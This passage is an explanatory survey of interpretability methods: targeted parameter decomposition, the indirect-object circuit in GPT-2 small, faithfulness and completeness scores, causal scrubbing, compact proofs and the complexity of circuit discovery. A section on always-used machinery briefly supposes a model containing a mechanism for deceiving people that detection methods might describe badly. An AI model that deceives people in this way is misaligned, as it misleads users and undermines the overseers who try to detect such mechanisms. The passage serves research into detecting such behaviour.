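Vigouroux and Sharkey train on two streams of text, the target inputs and general text. The target inputs are a narrow set and produce activations in only a few directions. Running the usual method on these inputs alone would let the pieces respond to other directions in any way without affecting the training loss, and removing pieces later would have unpredictable effects on other text. On the target inputs, the pieces have to reproduce the model's output while an adversary removes the remainder Δ. On general text, Δ stays fully in place and handles everything that the target inputs don't use. Pieces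 that the model needs on general text still add to the loss, which pushes anything irrelevant to the target inputs into Δ.

They first used this method to find everything the same four-layer model uses on CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 pieces. A model made of these pieces alone had a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the original on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. In English, it tended to repeat "the". Removing all 1,638 pieces would have harmed predictions on much more than CSS, because the model also uses many of them on other text. But some were very specific, such as one that matters for indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing that piece harmed only the CSS predictions.

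The second experiment used a 12-layer model, about the size of GPT-2 small, and two common lines of Python. The model completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 pieces, some of which mattered for only one of the two lines. Removing the pieces specific to one line erased its completion and barely affected other text. Removing pieces found with the obvious approach severely affected other text.

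They then took a piece specific to "numpy" and one specific to "pandas" and swapped the directions the two pieces write. The model now completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", even in the middle of ordinary code. The swap worked for both pairs of pieces they tried. This is stronger evidence than the removals, because training rewards pieces for being safe to remove but not for being possible to rewire. However, this is an easy case, since the model had memorised two short sequences.

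The pieces this method finds depend on the target inputs. For the same two lines of Python, it found 77 pieces in the four-layer model, while the full decomposition uses at least 1,708. The method may merge two pieces that are always active together on the target inputs, and only a wider choice of inputs would show that they are separate.

Every version of the method can also miss redundant mechanisms. If a network has two mechanisms that can each produce the output alone, the pressure to use few pieces favours keeping only one of them. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small network with two attention layers so that either layer could copy a number without the other, and their decomposition missed many of the redundant pieces. They also saw preliminary signs of this problem in the CSS experiment, though not in the one with "numpy" and "pandas" in the 12-layer model. Anyone who relied on such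 a decomposition to make a model forget something might leave a second copy in place.

### Machinery that a network uses all the time

One criticism from outside the research group is of the assumption that a network needs few components on any input. A language model's most important mechanisms may be useful on a large share of tokens. For example, a mechanism for deceiving people might matter on one token in 10,000 in the text a model first trains on, but on many more once later training has made the model an assistant. A method that looks for rarely used components could describe such a mechanism badly.

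VPD can find pieces that are almost always in use, such as the pair behind attention to recent tokens. It has more difficulty dividing up a larger part of the network that every input needs. In the toy network with five inputs, VPD split the middle matrix into two pieces that were always needed, but many other pairs with the same sum would have worked equally well. Bushnaq and colleagues have a procedure that groups pieces needed at the same positions, so it could put the divided part back together. But if that part makes up much of a matrix, the result may be no easier to understand than the matrix was.

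## Measuring how much of a computation an explanation covers

Part of a network can be enough to produce an output even when the network also used other parts to produce it. Running that part alone won't show whether other parts contributed, so researchers also disable the same components in the part and in the whole network and compare the effects. Much of what they know about such tests comes from studying a single circuit in GPT-2 small.

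### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied the task Franco and colleagues later used to test ACC++. In this task, the model has to choose between two names. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", the indirect object. They generated many such sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong name. It averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of the sentences.

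The circuit they found contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. It works in three main steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat. A few induction heads send the same signal by another route, with help from previous-token heads.
2. At the final "to", four heads attend to the second "John" and pass the signal on. This changes the queries of the heads in the next step, so that they attend less to "John".
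3. Three "name movers" therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

Two more heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the circuit backwards from the logits. It measured one head's direct effect on another part of the model by replacing the head's output, along that path alone, with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. It also checked what the name mover heads copy by applying each head's output-value matrix to the vectors of many names. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

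The signal in step 2 was mainly about where the repeated name first appeared, and less about which name it was. When the researchers reversed the position information and left the name information unchanged, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model gave "John" the higher logit on average. But they didn't trace what the MLPs do. Removing every MLP after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task, so the explanation would be incomplete even if its account of the attention heads were perfect.

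### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues ablated all three known name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated, including eight that the researchers named backup name movers. Of the two heads that normally lower the correct name's logit, one lowered it less and the other began to raise it.

Suppose one head normally contributes 3 to the logit difference, and a backup head contributes nothing unless the first is ablated, in which case it contributes 2.8. Ablating the first head lowers the total by only 0.2, and ablating only the backup changes nothing. Someone who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters much, although ablating both would lower the total by 3.

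Multiplying every ablation result by a constant can't correct for compensation because, as Hu and colleagues point out, the amount of compensation varies between inputs. Its cause is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues suspect dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours backup components.

Whether an explanation should include the backup components depends on what it is for. They add little to the output when the network is intact, so an account of how it completed one sentence could almost leave them out. Anyone who wants to predict what happens after an edit to the network has to know about them.

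### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues defined three scores for their circuit. Let *M* be the whole model, *C* the circuit, and *F(X)* the average logit difference after ablating everything outside *X*. They ablated a head by replacing its output with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. The head can then still signal that a name should come next, but not which one.

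The first score, faithfulness, is the gap

$$|F(M)-F(C)|,$$

which should be small. This is a narrower meaning than the usual one, since it compares only outputs. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference.

A circuit can pass this test and still omit half of the mechanism. Imagine a network with two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, either of which is enough for a logit difference of 3. An explanation that mentions only $C_1$ has perfect faithfulness. Completeness therefore requires the explanation and the network to stay similar after the same damage. For every set of parts *K* within the circuit, the gap

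$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means "with *K* removed". In the example, removing $C_1$ leaves the explanation empty, with a logit difference of 0, while the network still has $C_2$ and scores 3.

The circuit's 26 heads can form about 67 million sets, too many to test. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or all the heads with one role, from both the circuit and the full model, the gap between the two was small and the circuit looked complete. They then built sets one part at a time, always adding the part that most widened the gap. Some of these sets produced gaps as large as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit fails the completeness test. The damaging sets usually mixed heads with different roles, and the researchers couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

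Minimality checks that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. For every part *v*, there should be some set *K* for which

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large. Removing other parts first is necessary because a part with a backup may look useless until the backup is gone. Every head in the circuit changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of *K*. That is a low bar. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied stricter statistical tests to published circuits, and that study found two from which it could remove 20% of the connections with little effect.

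A comparison with a smaller circuit shows that a circuit can score well on faithfulness and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues halved the number of heads by leaving out the backup heads, the heads that lower the right name's logit, and a few others. The smaller circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46. But removing random heads, or all the heads with one role, easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete. The step-by-step search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

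They also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. This result supports the first step of the account, using sentences that were not used to find the circuit. The researchers acknowledge, however, that someone could have thought of the trick without knowing the circuit.

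### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The figure of 87% depends on how the researchers ablated the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the same circuit in several other ways. They expressed faithfulness as the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers, and varied three choices:

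- whether to ablate whole heads or only the connections that the circuit leaves out
- whether to replace an activation with an average or with its value on one other sentence
- whether to ablate at every position in the text or to spare the positions that the circuit specifies

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, which mean that the circuit gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Ablating individual connections and sparing the specified positions matches the original hypothesis most closely, and it gave a median score well over 100%. A score that high is no better than 100%, because the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does, and there is no upper limit. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in the small model Pythia-70m with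 a faithfulness of 3.48, where 1 would be a perfect match.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentages first.

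Scores also varied widely between sentences. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero. A circuit that overshoots on some sentences and falls short on others can therefore look accurate on average while describing few of them well.

No single ablation is the correct one, because each tests something different. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the activation on this connection with its value on another input therefore changes nothing, so by that test the connection isn't in the circuit. Replacing it with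 zero removes the information and breaks the network. Earlier researchers had compared the results of automatic circuit-finding methods with the list of connections that matter under zero ablation, although the methods themselves replaced activations with values from other inputs. The methods seemed to make mistakes because of this mismatch, and all of them recovered the circuit perfectly once the list was based on the same ablation they used.

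Averaging over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the 26 heads explain how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, but not how it predicts a name in the first place. A completeness score means little unless the researchers also say which of these tasks they are explaining.

### Causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the circuit contains the right parts, but not whether the researchers are right about what those parts do. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a stricter test, which requires a hypothesis about what information each part carries. The test then replaces every activation with one from another input that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is correct.

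Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. We hypothesize that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, a later part combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. If the input is (5, 6, 7), we can replace A's activation with its value on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. We can replace B's with its value on (1, 9, 2), and C's with its value on any input. If the hypothesis is right, the answer stays the same. If A instead responds to the size of the first number and the network uses that, the answer may change.

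Redwood Research tested the standard account of induction heads on a two-layer model without MLPs. According to this account, a head's query and value come directly from the current token, and its key comes from the token before. On text where induction should help, this account recovered 35% of the model's performance. Redwood then let the head match three tokens in a row instead of one, let the query and value use more of the first layer's output at the same position, and accounted separately for three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token. These changes raised the figure to 86%. The simple account was right about where the main information came from but left out most of what made the heads useful.

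A second experiment used a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. A hypothesis about what three of its heads contribute recovered 88% of the performance. Adding claims about how those heads get their information lowered this to 72%, because a more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements and can fail in more ways.

These percentages are generous because 0% is set at the loss when the model's answers are shuffled among the inputs. That loss is very high, since the model is nearly always confident. A score of 72% corresponded to a loss of 1.22, but about 26% of the sequences were balanced, so a program that ignored the brackets and always gave a 26% probability of balance would have had a loss of only 0.57.

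Causal scrubbing can also accept a false or incomplete hypothesis. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a part detects. A hypothesis can also score better by leaving out parts that work against the right answer, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that lower the right name's logit. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* argues that the test can't distinguish between hypotheses that always give the same output. A reply to it points out that this depends on how detailed the hypotheses are. If a hypothesis specifies the steps of one sorting method and the network uses another, the replacements should disrupt the network even though both methods sort correctly.

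Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote in a comment on Redwood Research's post that he still considered it the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour someone had explained. He also thought that nobody had yet produced a very faithful explanation of a network that wasn't a toy. According to another comment, the explanation of a network that does modular addition held up quite well under the same test, which is consistent with his view because that network is a toy.

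### "The princess lost her crown"

The removal tests for parameter components give a particularly clear example of an account that is sufficient but incomplete. After "The princess lost", the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of pieces that would keep this prediction, in two ways. In one search, the set only had to work when they removed the other pieces completely, and it contained six pieces. In the other, an adversary could remove the others by any amounts and in any combination, and the set contained 150. These are the probabilities of "her" when they tested each set:

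| Pieces kept | Others removed completely | Others removed by random amounts | Others removed by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four of the six pieces in the explanation carry the information that the subject is female from "princess" to the position of "lost". The other two respond to the verb and raise the logits of pronouns. The same six pieces also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

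The six pieces are real parts of the computation. If we remove just the last of the four pieces that carry the subject's gender, the full model's top prediction changes to "his". But this doesn't show that the rest of the network is irrelevant. For one thing, the six pieces alone give "her" a much higher probability than the full model does. The search selected only for a high probability of "her", so it could succeed by removing whatever makes other words more likely.

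Suppose the six pieces raise the logit of "her" by 3, while one group of other pieces raises "the" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. If we remove both groups, the network still predicts "her", but if we remove only the second, it predicts "the". The network's answer therefore depends on the second group cancelling the first, and the six-piece account includes neither. Bushnaq and colleagues give essentially this explanation, that the six pieces are enough to promote "her" but don't suppress the pathways that would predict something else.

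Random removals didn't reveal the problem, probably because they rarely remove one group and leave the other. A search that used random removals found 14 pieces, which also fell below 0.0005 when an adversary chose the removals.

An adversary may exploit noise that we wouldn't want to call part of the computation, so the collapse alone doesn't prove that all of the other 144 pieces matter. Another prompt gives evidence without an adversary. The model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 as the next token after "<u, v". Removing a few second-layer attention pieces from the full model lowered this to 0.015, so they clearly matter. But when Bushnaq and colleagues started with only a set of 158 pieces and everything else completely removed, removing the same attention pieces left the probability at almost exactly 1, so they would have counted as unnecessary under the lenient test.

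Even the 150 pieces are not a complete explanation. Their probability of 0.443 is below the full model's 0.586, and the adversary had only four steps to find harmful removals. Bushnaq and colleagues also interpreted only the main pathways. When they repeated the experiment with "The prince lost his crown", they found 160 pieces. Of the original 150, 95 reappeared at the same positions, which means that much of the machinery a complete explanation would have to cover is not specific to princesses.

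### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

Even if the 150 pieces withstood every removal, drawing arrows between them would not explain how they compute the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish an attribution graph from a computational graph, which states the function that turns each part's inputs into its output. One can run a computational graph on an input and get the answer, but doing this with an attribution graph requires going back to the original model.

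In their graphs, the arrow from piece *s* to piece *t* has the strength

$$E_{s\to t}=\left(\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}\right)^{\!*}a_s\,g_s,$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the pieces' activations on the prompt and $g_s$ is the causal importance of *s*. The star means that the gradient includes only the direct effect of *s* on *t*, not effects that pass through other pieces.

Different functions can have the same arrows. Suppose *t* receives two inputs, *u* = 2 and *v* = 3, both with a causal importance of 1. If *t* computes *uv*, its value is 6. The gradients are 3 and 2, so both arrows have a strength of 6. If *t* instead computes 3*u* + 2*v* − 6, its value and both arrow strengths are the same. But if both inputs double, the first function gives 24 and the second gives 18. The arrows describe the function's slope at only one point, so you can't predict the value of *t* on another prompt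 from the arrows alone.

The transcoder graphs described earlier come closer, because their arrows add up exactly. But they take their attention patterns and error terms from one run of the original model, so each new prompt requires another run of that model.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe their own explanations as incomplete. A computational graph would also have to include how pieces combine at the neurons, where the nonlinear functions act. Their early results suggest that these combinations tend to be simpler than they could be, but the researchers don't regard this as strong evidence. Attribution graphs are still useful for finding where information went and choosing which parts to study or ablate.

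### Unexplained remainders

Methods that rewrite activations as features also leave something out before anyone draws a graph. If *x* is an activation vector, $\hat x$ is its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder and $\bar x$ is the average activation, the unexplained share of the variance is

$$\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2}.$$

For a transcoder, *x* is the MLP's output and $\hat x$ is the transcoder's imitation of it.

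The share of variance that a reconstruction leaves unexplained is a poor measure of how much of the behaviour is missing. For example, an activation might consist of two independent numbers, with variances of 99 and 1. A reconstruction that captures the first perfectly and replaces the second with its average leaves only 1% of the variance unexplained. But if later layers use only the second number, the reconstruction has lost everything they use. A reconstruction can also leave much of the variance unexplained and still preserve most of the behaviour, if most of the error lies in directions that later layers don't use.

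A more direct test is to put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much worse its predictions become. The earlier figures for pretraining compute recovered come from tests of this kind. Both the sparse autoencoder in GPT-4 and VPD without its unneeded pieces left a large share of that compute unrecovered.

Keeping only the features that seem relevant to one task can leave out even more. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* reports a circuit of sparse features in Google's Gemma with a faithfulness of just 0.07. On a second type of sentence, faithfulness was 0.23, similar to that of earlier circuits built from such features. Lowering the threshold for including a feature moved faithfulness slowly and unevenly closer to 1, so capturing the full mechanism would probably take many more features.

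## Complete explanations as proofs, and what they cost

The faithfulness and completeness scores described so far compare a network with an altered version of itself on a sample of inputs, so an explanation can score well and still be wrong about other inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter test. An explanation must help to prove, from the parameters, how well the network does on all its inputs. Running the network on every input is also a proof, but it gives no insight, and a good explanation should make a shorter proof possible.

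Their proofs have two parts. One is a program *C* that calculates a number from a network's parameters. The other is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy:

$$C(M)\le \mathrm{accuracy}(M)\quad\text{for every network } M \text{ of the given design}.$$

Running the program *C* on a trained network gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for that network. Gross and colleagues measure the length of the proof by the number of arithmetic operations this takes. A program that always outputs 0 gives a very short proof, but its guarantee is trivial. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most operations.

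Because the inequality holds for every network of that design, a mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) praises the method for testing an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. However, the method tests them only for the chosen measure of performance, so a proof that a network is at least 95% accurate doesn't explain its mistakes.

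### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head, no MLP and 32-dimensional vectors. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and running all of them would not have been feasible with more than four numbers per input. The transformers averaged 99.92% accuracy.

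The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Its query-key matrix scores each number almost entirely by its size. The score rises by about 1.24 from one number to the next, so a number gets about 3.4 times the attention weight of the number just below it. If the input is 50 and three 49s, the 50 still gets 53% of the attention. The output-value matrix then raises the logit of whatever the head attends to. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only 7⁴ = 2,401 inputs consist entirely of such numbers.

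The first big saving comes from the way attention adds things up. Let *m* be the largest number in the input, *q* the number in the last position (from which the head attends) and *c* some wrong answer. If we ignore the order of the numbers, the network prefers *m* to *c* when

$$\sum_j a_j\,G(x_j,c)+D(q,c)>0.$$

Here $a_j$ is the attention weight on the number $x_j$, and $G(x_j,c)$ is how much attending fully to that number would raise the logit of *m* relative to that of *c*. $D(q,c)$ is the contribution of the last number's own embedding, which reaches the logits without passing through the head. Because of the softmax, $a_j$ is proportional to $e^{s_j}$, where $s_j$ is the attention score, so the condition is the same as

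$$\sum_j e^{s_j}\big(G(x_j,c)+D(q,c)\big)>0.$$

Once we fix *m*, *q* and *c*, each number adds a term that doesn't depend on the other numbers. The sum for (50, 20, 31, 48) is therefore exactly the average of the sums for (50, 20, 20, 48) and (50, 31, 31, 48). If the network gets both of those right, it must get the mixed input right too. The proof needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, and it uses the worst-case order for them.

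This makes the proof about four million times shorter, and it still guarantees 95.3% accuracy. The advantage grows with input length. With ten positions there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs to run, while this proof's length grows only with the square of the number of positions. But the argument relies mostly on the network's design and explains little of what the network learned.

Shorter proofs have to use the learned mechanism. Since attention depends mainly on size, a proof can avoid checking every combination of three numbers by grouping those well below the largest and assuming the worst case for the group. But this requires bounding parts of the calculation separately, which can greatly weaken the guarantee. Suppose the network's margin is the sum of two parts. When some number *y* is 1, the parts are 10 and 0, and when *y* is 2, they are 0 and 10. The margin is always 10, but adding the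 minimum of each part guarantees only 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average effect of *y* from one part to the other before taking the minimums.

These are the average guarantees for some of their 102 strategies:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
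| Also group the smaller numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without moving average effects | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Group the smaller numbers and simplify the attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Simplify the attention scores and the direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The last two strategies use more of the explanation but don't shorten the proof, partly because Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to check the copying step without multiplying out its matrices. The researchers also counted how many numbers each proof leaves unexplained. The proof that runs every input leaves about 2³⁰, one for each of the 64 logits on each input. Checking inputs with three different numbers leaves about 2¹⁴, and the shorter proofs leave 2¹² or 2¹³.

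The quality of the explanation affected the guarantee even among proofs of the same length. Simplifying the attention scores means treating them as a single pattern that depends only on the size of the attended number. The proofs generally gave better guarantees for those of the 151 networks where this simplification was more accurate. In the clearest case, how closely the scores matched a single pattern accounted for 41% of the variance in the guarantee. However, Gross and colleagues admit that their proofs taught them nothing qualitatively new about the networks.

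### Why small errors loosen the bound

Ablation usually replaces the unexplained parts of a network with average or typical values, but a proof must hold even for the most harmful values that haven't been ruled out. In these networks, the main pattern in the attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so ignoring the rest does little harm. But the table of scores is a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst way, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

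Multiplying out the matrices would show that the leftovers do little harm, but a short proof is meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, some networks may work reliably without a compact proof that they do, even when someone has correctly described everything important about them.

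A proof may give a poor guarantee because the explanation behind it is wrong, or only because the explanation leaves too many harmless details open. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) gives some evidence on how to tell which. It covers networks that learn to combine the elements of a group, as in modular addition or in performing one rotation after another. Earlier researchers had claimed to understand these networks but had missed much of their internal structure. Proofs based on a new explanation strongly supported it in a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proofs failed turned out not to fit the explanation, so in this study a failed proof was often a sign that the explanation was wrong for that network.

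### Proofs for larger networks

The networks that find the largest number have no MLPs. Nanda and colleagues checked the MLP step of the modular-addition network by running every pair of numbers. This takes roughly as many operations as the number of inputs multiplied by the number of MLP parameters. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) aims for proofs that take roughly the sum of the two, which is about the minimum if the proof has to read each parameter once.

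Depth is a greater obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build a proof automatically for a language model with 33 million parameters. It uses a crosscoder, a set of learned features that each describe activations in several layers at once. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error after layer *l*, then

$$\varepsilon_l\le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\tau_l,$$

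where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and $\tau_l$ is the new error that it adds. If every layer could triple a difference, ten layers could multiply an early error by 59,049, even if they hardly ever did so on real text. The resulting guarantee for the whole model is vacuous, although the guarantee for a single MLP layer is not.

Part of the new error arises because the proof treats each neuron as responding to only one feature at a time. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature supplied on average just 30% of a neuron's total feature input. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised this to 80%, but also increased reconstruction error by 20%. Choosing different features can therefore make proofs easier without changing the model, but so far this hasn't been enough.

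Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a narrower result about GPT-2, a limit on how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can depart from the part of the model it stands in for when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms. For each layer, they enclosed the resulting activations in a continuous region and proved a limit that holds everywhere in it. In the first layer, the autoencoder's error limit was typically below 1 for every entry of the activation vector. That is not especially small, because the synonyms themselves changed GPT-2's activations by similar amounts.

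The limits were much worse in later layers. Weak proofs were not the only cause, because Ladner and Althoff also searched for actual bad cases and found errors that grew with depth. Retraining the autoencoder for one layer with this test in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90%. But these guarantees apply to one layer at a time, because current verification programs can't carry such a region through the whole model.

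### Estimates in place of proofs

One alternative is to give up the guarantee and assume that unexplained errors are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Gross and colleagues suggest this, and the Alignment Research Center has pursued it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating a network's average output from its parameters without running it on any input.

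Suppose a neuron's total input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the neuron sets negative numbers to zero, its average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. The next layer adds up many such outputs, so the method must also track how they vary together and how far they depart from a normal distribution. It carries these summaries, called cumulants, from layer to layer. Tracking more of them usually improves the estimate but takes more computation.

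Wu and colleagues tested this on MLPs with random parameters and 256 neurons per layer. For the same amount of computation, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of random sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating rare outputs. With enough computation for about 5,700 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for anything rarer than one in 5,700. The new method had a relative error of less than 30% for outputs 100 times rarer. Estimating rare outputs matters because the Alignment Research Center's larger plan, described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe.

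An estimate of this kind can be wrong without warning, though, and the method has good theoretical support only for random parameters, which contain no learned algorithm to explain. Trained networks are much harder. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of very small trained networks, including one with 432 parameters that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. The Center's researchers had failed to understand that network fully, and said that even matching random sampling on it would be a major breakthrough.

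Wu and colleagues conjecture that reasoning about a network's mechanisms can always match or beat sampling, provided that one also knows how training selected the parameters. For example, someone could then estimate how often one chess network would beat another without having them play. If they are right that this knowledge of training is needed, the finished parameters may not be enough to find a good estimate efficiently, even though they determine the answer exactly.

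### How hard it is to find an explanation

Someone still has to find the explanation behind a short proof. Complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size, usually in the worst case. A problem is tractable if some method always solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps never exceeds a fixed power of the size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" is quick to check given a solution. One example is deciding whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for any of them would yield one for all of them and prove that P = NP, which most researchers doubt.

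This difficulty extends to neural networks because neurons can act as logic gates. If inputs are 0 or 1 and a neuron sets negative totals to zero, a neuron that computes $1-x$ is a NOT gate, and one that computes $x_1+x_2-1$ is an AND gate. Any formula can therefore be rewritten as an MLP, and the MLP outputs 1 for some input exactly when the formula can be true.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, classified questions about which inputs explain an MLP's decision. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, did the same for circuits, which they define as sets of neurons:

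| Question about an MLP | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* input values change the decision? | NP-complete | Barceló and colleagues |
| Do these input values settle the decision, whatever the others are? | coNP-complete | Barceló and colleagues |
| Do any *k* or fewer of the input values settle it? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Barceló and colleagues |
| With some input values fixed, how many inputs does the MLP accept? | #P-complete | Barceló and colleagues |
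| Can a circuit of at most *k* neurons give the same output on one input? | NP-complete | Adolfi and colleagues |
| Can such a circuit give the same output on every input? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Adolfi and colleagues |
| Which circuit gives the same output on one input and contains a known neuron that it can't do without? | Polynomial time | Adolfi and colleagues |

For problems in coNP, a "no" answer is quick to check because one counterexample is enough. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems about whether some choice works against every possible case, and researchers believe that the hardest of these are harder than anything in NP. #P contains counting problems. Computing a classifier's exact accuracy also requires counting, which helps explain why compact proofs give only a lower bound. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) suggests that several security questions are likely #P-complete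 as well when the answer is a proportion instead of a yes or no.

The coNP result also limits how short proofs can be. If NP and coNP are different, as most researchers believe, then no system of proofs that are quick to check can give a reasonably short proof of every true statement of the second kind in the table. In that case, for some networks, certain input values settle the decision, but even the shortest proof of this would be impractically long.

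Adolfi and colleagues found that searching for small circuits remains hard even if the network has few layers or the circuit is small, and that getting reliably close to the smallest circuit is also hard. The last question in the table is easy because one can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons left just before the change form the circuit, which needs the last neuron removed but may not need many of the others. Popular automatic methods also remove one component at a time, and Adolfi and colleagues think this is why these methods often find circuits that are larger than necessary or fail on new inputs.

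### What the hardness results assume

NP-hard questions have no polynomial-time method only if P and NP are different, which nobody has proved. The claim that small circuits and shallow networks don't help depends on a stronger assumption about a class called W[1]. The standard example is finding *k* points in a graph that are all connected to one another, and the assumption is that no method solves this in time polynomial in the size of the graph with an exponent that doesn't depend on *k*. Barceló and colleagues also show that one of their questions is harder for deeper networks, such as those with 36 layers rather than 6, but only by assuming that each class in a related series is harder than the one before.

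None of these assumptions is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a basic version of the formula problem, takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for *n* variables and some fixed *c* above 0. In October 2026, an algorithm from OpenAI refuted it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it too, and both algorithms can also count solutions. In a post on the blog Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial multiplied by

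$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

This is still far from polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. The improvement is very gradual. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the unknown constant, the factor that multiplies *n* in the exponent is about 1.05 for 1,000 variables and 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for many other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. It therefore doesn't automatically speed up the search for circuits.

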